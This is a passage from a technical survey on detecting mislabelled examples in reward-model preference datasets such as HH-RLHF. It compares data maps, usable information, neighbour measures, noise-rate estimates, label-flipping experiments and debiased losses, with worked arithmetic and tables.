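A data map plots every example by these two numbers. If a model trains for four epochs, an example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has high confidence (0.95) and low variability (0.03), and counts as easy to learn. One with 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 has a variability of 0.27 and counts as ambiguous. One that stays between 0.05 and 0.10 is hard to learn, because the model keeps predicting the other label.

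For a preference pair, $p_e$ is the logistic function of the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice, so a developer only has to save the gaps. Reward models are often trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, in which case the developer would have to measure the gaps several times within that epoch or do a longer run only for the map.

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the map on WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. They flipped 1% of the labels, retrained the language model RoBERTa, and fitted a simple detector that used only confidence. The detector made no mistakes on a test set with equal numbers of flipped and clean examples, while one based on variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. But the test was easy, because they flipped examples from the easy-to-learn region, where a wrong label stands out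 most.

The detector did much worse on the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels, and judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the others. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, the detector found about 20 problem examples and missed about 5,000. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it flagged 15,000 of 500,000 examples. The rates there were 76% and 4%, so it would have found a bit over a third of the problem examples. These figures are rough because the samples were small, but they show that a detector can do well on planted errors and still miss most of the natural ones.

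Low confidence was also correlated with disagreement between annotators on SNLI, so it does not distinguish a mistake from a contested question. Hard examples can also be valuable. RoBERTa trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande reached 87.6% on a separate test of the same skill, compared with 86.0% after training on the full dataset.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much an example's input helps a model to predict its label. They fine-tune one model $g'$ on the normal data and another, $g$, on the same labels with every input left empty. Pointwise usable information (PVI) is the difference between their log-probabilities for the recorded label of a held-out example:

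$$PVI(z_i \to c_i) = \log_2 g'[z_i](c_i) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](c_i)$$

A negative value means that the input made the recorded label look less likely, and some of the lowest-scoring examples in a dataset of grammatical judgments were mislabelled. For preference pairs in random order, the second model can only predict 50%, so PVI is one minus the first model's loss in bits and ranks the pairs exactly as the held-out loss does. A reward gap of 3 gives a PVI of 0.93 if the label agrees and −3.40 if it doesn't.

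### The H-CAT benchmark

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) point out in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* that researchers have used "hard" for different problems and have mostly tested their scores on labels flipped uniformly at random. Their benchmark, the Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT), has three groups of hard examples. Mislabelled examples have ordinary features but a wrong label. Outliers have features that the original source of the data would never produce. Atypical examples are rare but valid. A developer might reasonably delete outliers but collect more examples like the atypical ones.

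| Kind of hardness | How H-CAT creates it in images | Possible counterpart in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mislabelling | Any wrong class, with equal probability | Accidental clicks |
| Asymmetric mislabelling | Some wrong classes more likely than others | None, because a pair has only two labels |
| Instance-dependent mislabelling | A plausible confusion, such as 7 for a handwritten 1 | A choice of the better-written but false answer |
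| Near outlier | Visual noise or a changed texture | Responses with damaged formatting |
| Far outlier | Photographs among handwritten digits | Garbled text |
| Atypical example | An image cut off at the edge or magnified | A valid pair on a rare subject |

Near outliers and atypical examples each come in two versions, which makes eight kinds in all.

Seedat and colleagues began with two image datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They chose these because fewer than 0.5% of the original labels are wrong, so nearly all the errors would be ones they had introduced. In each run they spoiled a known share of the examples, trained a neural network on the whole dataset, and scored every example with 13 methods. The share ranged from 10% to 50%, except for far outliers and atypical examples, where it ranged from 5% to 25% because examples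 that make up half of a dataset aren't atypical. They tested over 14,000 setups in total, including two networks, three repetitions and further tests on tables of numbers.

Nine of the methods use measurements taken during training, including data maps, the average loss, and a count of how often the model gets an example wrong after getting it right. Three use other statistics of the model's predictions. The last one measures the distance from an example to the average of the examples in its recorded class. H-CAT doesn't test kDN. It also leaves out methods that need repeated training or an extra model, which rules out PVI and would rule out instance hardness.

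Many of the methods don't define a cut-off above which an example counts as hard, so the researchers scored the whole ranking in two ways. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision (the share of flagged examples that are spoiled) and recall (the share of spoiled examples that are flagged) over all possible cut-offs. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the chance that a random spoiled example ranks as harder than a random untouched one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on the second measure, and its score on the first equals the share of the data that is spoiled.

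Uniform mislabelling and far outliers were much easier to find than instance-dependent mislabelling and atypical examples. Methods based on the model's confidence during training, such as data maps, were the best general choice. They also gave some of the most stable rankings when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start. Differences between methods of the same type were mostly not statistically significant.

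Detection became much worse as the share of spoiled examples rose towards a half. A random ranking's precision-recall score rises with that share, so the scoring can't explain the decline. A more likely reason is that the model also learns from the spoiled examples, so they stand out less as their share grows. Seedat and colleagues advise using such methods only when the share is low. They also stress that no method can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

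Distance to the class average did very well on instance-dependent mislabelling, although the researchers recommend distance methods mainly for changes in the inputs. Applied to difference vectors, this method would be essentially the same as GEOALIGN's comparison with the average direction of improvement. However, its success may be partly due to how H-CAT creates these errors. In the published example code, the wrong label depends only on the class, so a mislabelled 1 becomes a 7 whether or not it looks like one. Real confusions would lie closer to the wrong class and be harder to find.

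### Newer benchmarks and tests on text

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of finding wrong labels, using both planted and naturally occurring errors. Each method had to flag as many examples as there were errors, and the researchers counted the errors it missed. No method was best in every test. The most reliable one averaged each label's predicted probability over all epochs, then compared the recorded label's average with the highest average among the other labels. With two classes, as in preference pairs, this gives the same ranking as data-map confidence, so two separate benchmarks favour the same score for such data. Scoring examples with models that had not trained on them, as instance hardness does, did not consistently help.

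This benchmark also used only images and tables. *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, 2026) applied data maps and confident learning to three Russian text datasets. Confident learning trains a model on part of the data, predicts labels for the rest, and flags an example if the model is unusually confident in a label other than the one given. The third column below gives the classifier's F1 score before filtering, averaged over the classes.

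| Task | Training examples | F1 before filtering | Share flagged by confident learning | Share flagged by data maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 49,123 | 0.94 | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Acceptability of sentences | 8,524 | 0.66 | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 0.64 | 35.5% | 11.0% |

Shevchenko and Bruches interpret the 35.5% as a sign of very noisy labels, but a weak model could equally explain it, since confident learning flagged more as the datasets got smaller and the classifier got worse. Removing the flagged examples beat removing the same number at random in five of six comparisons, so the methods found examples of below-average value. But filtering beat training on the full dataset only once, when confident learning raised F1 on the smallest dataset from 0.644 to 0.658.

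Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, computed seven measures on five English text tasks with 220 models. The average loss had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with instance hardness and 0.42 with the forgetting count, so a developer who switched measures would check rather different examples. PVI had little relation to the loss, which is odd because four of the tasks had two classes of about equal size. On such tasks, PVI and the loss from the same model should rank examples almost identically. The way they computed or averaged the scores may explain the discrepancy.

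Neither text study used data with known errors, so neither can show what share of the errors a method finds. They make it doubtful that the share of examples a method flags is a good estimate of the noise rate, but they don't overturn the results from images.

### From images to preference pairs

The correct label for a picture of a digit is nearly always clear, but under the Bradley–Terry model, some people will choose the lower-scored response even without any labeling accidents. This limits how well even a developer who knew the true rewards could detect accidental labels. Suppose that accidents flip 10% of the labels at random. Among pairs with a true reward gap of 3, about 14% of the labels will contradict the rewards, and 69% of those will be accidents. At a gap of 1, about 32% will contradict the rewards, but only 23% of those will be accidents. The rest will be ordinary variation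 in people's choices. Any score based on the reward gap will therefore produce many false alarms on close pairs.

Errors in preference data may also be common enough to weaken detection. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of pairs. If they disagreed only because of mistakes, and both groups made mistakes independently and equally often, each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences in preference, so the true error rate is probably lower, but it could easily exceed the lowest mislabelling rate that H-CAT tested.

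The overall share of errors matters less than how they cluster. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and similar pairs would otherwise all agree. If the errors are spread evenly, a wrongly labelled pair has a kDN of about 0.95 and a correct one about 0.05, so the errors are easy to find. But suppose all 500 are among 700 pairs in which a fluent false answer competes with a plain true one. Within this region, the wrong labels have a kDN of about 0.29 and the right ones about 0.71. A developer who deleted the high-scoring pairs would remove the 200 correct labels and keep the 500 errors. Scores from training would probably fail in the same way, because the reward model would learn the annotators' mistake as the rule for that region. H-CAT's tests on images provide little evidence about this case, since they vary the overall share of errors but not how strongly the errors cluster among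 similar examples.

Atypical pairs carry the opposite risk. A correctly labelled pair about a drug interaction may have low confidence simply because the data contain few others like it. If the developer mistakes it for an error and deletes it, the data will cover that region even more thinly. The distance between its prompt and similar prompts would show that the pair is isolated, but not whether its label is right.

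## Label noise in HH-RLHF and three other datasets

Benchmarks with planted errors start from data whose labels are nearly all correct. HH-RLHF's labels are not that accurate, judging by how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowdworkers. Some researchers have used trained reward models to estimate how many of its labels are wrong. Others have deliberately flipped labels in HH-RLHF and other datasets to measure how much a reward model's accuracy falls.

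### Scoring every pair with ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF training pairs, shuffling the order of the data each time. Write $d_m$ for the reward gap that model $m$ gives in favour of the response the annotator chose. For every pair, they computed the mean and the standard deviation of the ten gaps:

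$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_m, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(d_m-\hat\mu)^2}$$

About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean. In these pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, even though they had trained on those same labels.

Averaging the models' Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of their gaps gives instance hardness. The probability that model $m$ assigns to the recorded label is $\sigma(d_m)$, so the definition from Smith and colleagues becomes

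$$IH = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\sigma(d_m)$$

The table shows three of the pairs that Wang and colleagues print, with the hardness that follows from their figures.

| Prompt | Chosen and rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Instance hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | "That's a tough one" chosen over a paragraph of advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | above 0.99 |
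| Setting up a running routine | One clarifying question chosen over another | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal chosen over an answer with an address | 9.16 | 0.99 | below 0.001 |

The mean gap and instance hardness rank most pairs similarly, but a single extreme model can make them differ. If nine models give a gap of 1 and one gives −12, the mean gap is −0.3, which suggests a wrong label, but the hardness is only 0.34. One model has limited influence on the hardness because a probability cannot go below zero.

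This version of instance hardness is weaker than the original. Smith and colleagues used nine different algorithms, while this one uses ten models of the same kind, which may all make the same mistakes. The models were also trained on the labels of the training pairs, so the measured hardness of those pairs is probably too low.

To separate incorrect labels from ambiguous ones, Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by mean gap and split them into ten equal groups. They trained a separate reward model on each group and tested it on held-out pairs. Models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Models trained on the remaining groups were much more accurate, although the highest group did not produce the best one. The researchers therefore called the lowest fifth of the data incorrect, the next fifth ambiguous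 and the rest normal.

Accuracy below chance is weaker evidence of labeling error than it seems, because ordinary variation in annotators' choices can also cause it. Even if annotators made no mistakes, some pairs would have labels that contradict the typical preference, and a model trained only on those pairs would rank responses backwards.

When Wang and colleagues plotted the standard deviation against the mean gap, it formed a U, with the lowest values in the middle, where the pairs are ambiguous, and the highest at both ends. All ten models scored the two questions about running about equally. The gaps varied most on pairs with large mean gaps, where the models scored the same response higher but by different margins. A developer who used a high standard deviation to find doubtful labels would therefore miss ambiguous pairs and check many of the clearest ones in the dataset.

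Wang and colleagues also compared the mean gap with GPT-4's labels on held-out pairs. None of the ten models had trained on these pairs, so the comparison in effect tests instance hardness on preference data. They sorted the pairs by mean gap into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the group with the lowest gaps.

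So when the reward models' scores strongly contradicted an annotator's label, GPT-4's judgment usually did too. This makes an accidental label likely in cases such as the one about studying, where the Bradley–Terry model gives a 0.3% probability of choosing the response that scored 5.86 lower. The comparison is less informative when the gap is moderate, because GPT-4's judgment would also contradict a label that reflected an unusual but sincere preference. GPT-4 and the reward models are also all language models, so they may share a bias toward long, thorough answers that some annotators did not want.

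### What the noise estimates count

The 25% figure has become a common estimate of the noise in HH-RLHF. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 20% to 30% for the dataset, which it takes from Wang and colleagues. Its range of 20% to 40% for open preference datasets in general also comes from other papers.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, on five datasets. HelpSteer is a set of rated responses from the chipmaker Nvidia, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) comes from the discussion site Reddit.

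| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged | Original form of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% | Overall score, 1 to 10 |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% | Comparison of two responses |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% | Comparison of two responses |

Every dataset with ratings has a lower figure than the datasets with comparisons. This may be due to how Pan and colleagues set up the task. Their reward models predict a label for one response at a time, and the 321,600 samples are about twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF. Each sample is therefore probably a single response labelled as chosen or rejected.

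Nobody can reliably predict such a label from the response alone, even if every annotator was right. Suppose a classifier has an exact measure of each response's quality but no information about its rival. A response that is better than 70% of possible rivals will still lose 30% of its comparisons. If the rivals are as varied as the responses themselves, the classifier's best possible predictions will be wrong a quarter of the time on average, even with no labelling errors, and a real classifier will do worse.

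Confident learning flags many of these wrong guesses when the classifier is weak, because its threshold for a label is the classifier's average confidence on examples with that label. If the classifier is never much more than 50% confident, the threshold is barely above 50%, and almost every wrong guess counts as a suspected error. The 38.97% may reflect the difficulty of judging a response without seeing the other one more than it reflects mistakes by the annotators.

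Pan and colleagues use the estimated noise rate to decide how much of the data their method should leave out of training. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would exclude nearly two-fifths of the responses.

Held-out accuracy offers a way to check all these estimates. Suppose that labels are wrong independently at rate $e$, in the held-out data as well as the training data, and that a model picks the truly better response on a share $a$ of the pairs. Its choice matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

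$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If $e$ is below one half, this is largest when $a$ is 1, so measured accuracy cannot exceed $1-e$. At an error rate of 38.97%, no model could score above 61.03% on HH-RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracies well above that limit. Their method, collaborative reward modelling (CRM), trains two reward models side by side. In each batch of pairs, each model selects the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. The models swap selections because a model that chose its own training pairs would keep the ones that fit its existing mistakes. Before each epoch, the method orders the pairs from the largest reward gap to the smallest, so that both models learn from clear cases first and stay at a similar level. On the original HH-RLHF labels, with a fifth of each batch left out, CRM raised held-out accuracy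 from 68.05% to 72.39%.

The table compares these results with a lower one from *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), which trained a policy with DPO and inferred its preferences from the probabilities it gives to responses. The last column shows how often each model would have to pick the truly better response to get its result if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Highest possible rate of independent errors | True accuracy needed if $e$ = 25% |
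|---|---|---|---|
| DPO policy (Cho and colleagues) | 63.3% | 36.7% | 76.6% |
| Standard reward model (Zhang and colleagues) | 68.05% | 31.95% | 86.1% |
| CRM (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.39% | 27.61% | 94.8% |

All three results rule out 38.97% as a rate of independent errors, and CRM's result also rules out most of the range from 20% to 40%. The estimate of 25% is possible only if a three-billion-parameter model is right about nearly 95% of pairs, including those on which people hesitate. An error rate of 10% would require the model's true accuracy to be 78%, which seems more plausible.

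A reward model can get past this limit if annotators make the same mistake on similar pairs, because it can learn the mistake and match their labels on held-out pairs as well. Wang and colleagues found a sign of this. Reward models trained on the original labels did better on the original held-out labels than models trained after flipping or softening suspicious ones, but they were less stable on pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. However, shared mistakes cannot justify the high estimates, because both methods count labels that contradict a trained model's predictions, and a model that has learned the annotators' mistake predicts the mistaken label.

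The estimates therefore probably include much besides labeling error. The share of pairs with a negative mean gap is the error rate of the combined models on their own training labels, and the models can be wrong too. Ordinary variation in people's choices could alone produce the whole 25%, for example if every pair had a true reward gap of 1.1. Some of the labels the models contradict will reflect lasting differences between annotators.

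HH-RLHF also combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels, which follow different standards. A short refusal can be the right choice in the harmlessness half but the wrong one in the helpfulness half, so a single model may mispredict correct labels in both. Wang and colleagues suspect such a conflict because their corrections improved harmlessness more than helpfulness.

### Flipping labels on purpose

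Researchers who add label noise themselves at least know how many labels they changed. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs from four datasets and trained reward models from four language models. The table gives the share of its best accuracy that each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS arena | SafeRLHF |
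|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Accuracy hardly changed until Shen and colleagues had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels, and scores on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench held up until about 40%. They conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise well.

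The percentages somewhat overstate how well the models did, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that. A model that kept 95.4% of its best accuracy would score 66.8% and retain most of its advantage over guessing, but one that kept 78.9% would score only 55.2% and lose about three-quarters of that advantage. This suggests that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned rather little from HH-RLHF with 30% of its labels flipped.

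The chat version of the same model did much better on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already trained it with human feedback that included part of this dataset, so it may have kept preferences from that training.

The added flips also act on labels that may already contain errors. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong beforehand, flipping 30% of all labels at random would raise the error rate to 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF has more existing noise because its models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% faster than those of UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF. But the same happened with LMSYS, where every model kept at least 92.4% of its accuracy, so the speed of this change is not a reliable measure of existing noise.

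They also suggest that better datasets can tolerate more noise, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. When they flipped labels in Skywork-Reward, a carefully filtered dataset, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.85% to 69.41% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 60.60% with 40%. The same kind of model trained on HH-RLHF fell from 66.53% to 65.78% and 64.42% on that benchmark. A model trained on a better dataset has more accuracy to lose, and one that starts with a mediocre score can look robust because its score has little room to fall.

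Shen and colleagues measured calibration error, the average difference between the probability a model predicts and how often the event happens. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, flipping 30% of the preference labels reduced this error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model was overconfident and the flips shrank its reward gaps. The lower error does not show that the model became better at identifying the preferred response. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model that predicts 50% for every pair in random order has no calibration error.

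As the gaps shrink, wrong labels become harder to find, even though the model's accuracy barely changes. Instance hardness is computed from the model's probabilities, so as these approach 50%, the hardness of every pair approaches 0.5 and wrong labels stand out less.

### Why random flips leave the ranking intact

Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, and that accidents flip each label with probability $e$. The share of labels in favour of the first response becomes

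$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

At a flip rate $e$ of 30%, an 80% preference becomes a 62% preference. The reward gap that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but the preferred response keeps the higher score. This holds for every preference as long as $e$ is below one half, so with enough pairs a reward model can still learn the right order.

Neighbour measures respond very differently. In a region where annotators would all agree apart from accidental errors, two neighbouring pairs carry conflicting labels whenever exactly one of them has been flipped. This happens with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 42% when 30% of labels are flipped. At that rate, a correctly labelled pair has an expected kDN of 0.3, because 30% of its neighbours carry flipped labels, and a flipped pair has an expected kDN of 0.7.

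| Flip rate | An 80% preference becomes | Expected kDN, correct label | Expected kDN, flipped label | Chance that the nearest neighbour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 32% |
| 30% | 62% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 42% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

If annotators were indifferent between the responses, neighbours would disagree 50% of the time. A region with 30% random flips therefore scores nearly as badly on N3 or average kDN as one with nothing to learn, although a reward model could recover the right order. Instance hardness has the same problem. A well-fitted model gives the majority label a probability of 70%, so the region's average hardness is also 0.42.

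These measures overstate how much harm random noise does, but they can still find individual wrong labels. How well they do so depends heavily on the number of neighbours. Suppose 30% of the labels are flipped, and a developer flags a pair when most of its neighbours disagree with its label. With five neighbours, this rule flags 84% of the flipped labels and 16% of the correct ones, so nearly a third of the flagged labels are correct. With 25 neighbours, it flags 98% of the flipped labels and 2% of the correct ones. But this calculation assumes that all 25 neighbours would have the same label without the flips, and a sparse region may not contain 25 such pairs.

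In practice, researchers have found random flips less reliably than that. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, then examined the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of those pairs, 78% were flipped for a standard reward model and 83% for CRM, compared with 40% expected from a random selection. Because they examined as many pairs as they had flipped, these percentages are also the shares of all flipped labels that were found. At this noise level, CRM scored 74.36% on RewardBench, compared with 67.56% for a single model that selected its own low-loss pairs. The difference supports their argument that a model's training data should not be selected by that model alone.

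### Flips that follow a pattern

Cho and colleagues compared random flips with flips that depend on length, which they chose so that shorter responses seemed to be better. They trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with three methods:

- DPO served as the baseline.
- Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.
- Their own method, GAPO, changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average gap in a batch. It then gives less weight to pairs whose own gap shrinks a lot.

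The table shows accuracy on the test set in percent.

| Method and type of flips | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
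| GAPO, by length | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

DPO lost 0.4 points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped at random and 9 points when the same share was flipped by length. The exact values are a little unstable, since DPO did worse with 10% of the labels flipped by length than with 20%, but flipping by length lowered accuracy more than random flipping for every method at every rate.

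Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below 50%, so it ranked more test pairs incorrectly than correctly. A plausible explanation is that methods of this kind give less weight to pairs that fit the model badly, and once a model has learned that shorter is better, those pairs are often the correctly labeled ones. CRM, which selects low-loss pairs, could fail in the same way if both of its models learned the same false rule.

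GAPO was the most robust, but its weights do not reliably identify even randomly flipped labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped at random, only 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Cho and colleagues themselves warn against treating the weights as a measure of data quality.

Clustered errors can hide individual wrong labels from kDN and also make the worse of two datasets look better. For example, two versions of a dataset might each have 10,000 pairs, all from regions where careful annotators would agree, and 3,000 wrong labels. In one version, the errors are scattered at random, so neighbours disagree 42% of the time, but a reward model can still learn the right order almost everywhere. In the other, all 3,000 errors fall on similar pairs, where a short wrong answer is labelled as better than a long correct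 one. Neighbours there agree almost perfectly, so kDN is close to zero except at the edge of the affected region, but the reward model learns the wrong order for 30% of the data.

Held-out accuracy is misleading in the same way. It cannot exceed 70% in the version with scattered errors, but it could approach 100% in the version with patterned errors, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. A developer who used kDN, instance hardness or held-out accuracy to choose between the two datasets would choose the more harmful one.

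Pan and colleagues' method is much like kDN. It compares each label with the model's predictions for similar examples and leaves out the examples whose labels fit worst. They acknowledge that it has a related weakness, because it assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are, and noise that resembles a systematic pattern could break this assumption.

Finding such errors requires labels from someone who does not share the mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data, which would be about 8,000 pairs for HH-RLHF. That is plenty for estimating the overall rate, but a topic that makes up 0.1% of the dataset would have only about eight pairs in the sample.

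### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known and the same for every pair, a developer can correct the training loss without finding any of the flipped labels. Write $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ for the usual loss, where $d$ is the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice. The debiased loss is

$$\ell_e(d) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(d) - e\,\ell(-d)}{1-2e}$$

The debiased loss subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label, and this share grows with the flip rate. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the truly preferred response in a pair scores 1 point higher. The usual loss for the correct label is 0.31. The debiased loss is −0.44 if the recorded label is correct and 2.06 if it is flipped. Since 70% of labels are correct, the average is $0.7 \times (-0.44) + 0.3 \times 2.06 = 0.31$, the same as the usual loss without noise.

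The correction makes training less stable as the flip rate rises. Dividing by $1-2e$ multiplies the difference between the two possible losses by 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%, by 5 at 40% and by 50 at 49%. The number of pairs needed for the same precision grows roughly with the square of these factors, so training needs about 6 times as many pairs at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the formula divides by zero, and no other loss could do better, because the labels are then random and contain no information about preferences.

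Zhang and colleagues tested this loss in reward models under the name rDPO. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Dataset and loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, standard | 68.05 | 66.47 | 59.99 |
| HH-RLHF, debiased | 69.22 | 65.88 | 56.39 |
| UltraFeedback, standard | 72.60 | 67.26 | 62.60 |
| UltraFeedback, debiased | 73.65 | 69.65 | 64.00 |

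The debiased loss helped on UltraFeedback at every noise level. On HH-RLHF it made little difference at 20% flips and reduced performance by 3.6 points at 40%. Existing label noise may partly explain this. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, flipping 40% would bring the true error rate to 45%, where the correction would be very unstable.

Overestimating the flip rate is especially dangerous because it would make the reward model far too confident on ordinary pairs. If the share of labels on similar pairs that favour one response exceeds $1-e$, where $e$ is the estimated flip rate, the average debiased loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so training widens the gap without limit. With the estimate of 38.97% for HH-RLHF, this would happen wherever more than 61% of the labels agree. That must be true of a large part of the dataset, since CRM matches over 72% of held-out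 labels.

A single rate for the whole dataset is unrealistic anyway, because people make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. Where annotators also marked the strength of their preference, developers have used it to give each pair its own probability. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe one scheme that turns four levels of preference, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", into probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. With $q$ for this probability, the loss is

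$$q\,\ell(d) + (1-q)\,\ell(-d)$$

Unlike the debiased loss, this loss is lowest at a moderate gap (about 2.9 for the strongest preferences and 0.6 for the weakest), so training doesn't push the model to become very confident about close pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues object that the four probabilities are arbitrary, and their method learns the boundaries between the levels from the data. Neither approach corrects mistakes that annotators share. For example, annotators who believe a fluent but false answer may well mark it as significantly better.

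## Pairs labelled by several people

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a label that contradicts a reward model could be an accident or a minority's sincere choice. A few datasets have labels from several people for every pair, which at least reveals how often people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels in two of them:

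- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Two labels come from crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) defines as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. Annotators could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better.
- HelpSteer2, the successor to Nvidia's HelpSteer, has about 12,000 pairs, including those that the public release leaves out because annotators disagreed too much. Three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

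They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one annotator's preference was significant. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

### Why people chose differently

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten sources in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

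| Class | Source | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
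| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

One underspecified prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response described the database server's qualities in the first person, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings. In an example of differing verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answered in 53.

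More than 75% of the disagreements involved an underspecified task or response style, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most reflect individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. This goes a little beyond their evidence. Length is a plausible reason for the split over the two necklace answers, but annotators who found both equally good and chose at random would have produced the same split. Classifying the sources of disagreement is also partly a matter of judgment, and three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset.

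### What reward models learn from contested pairs

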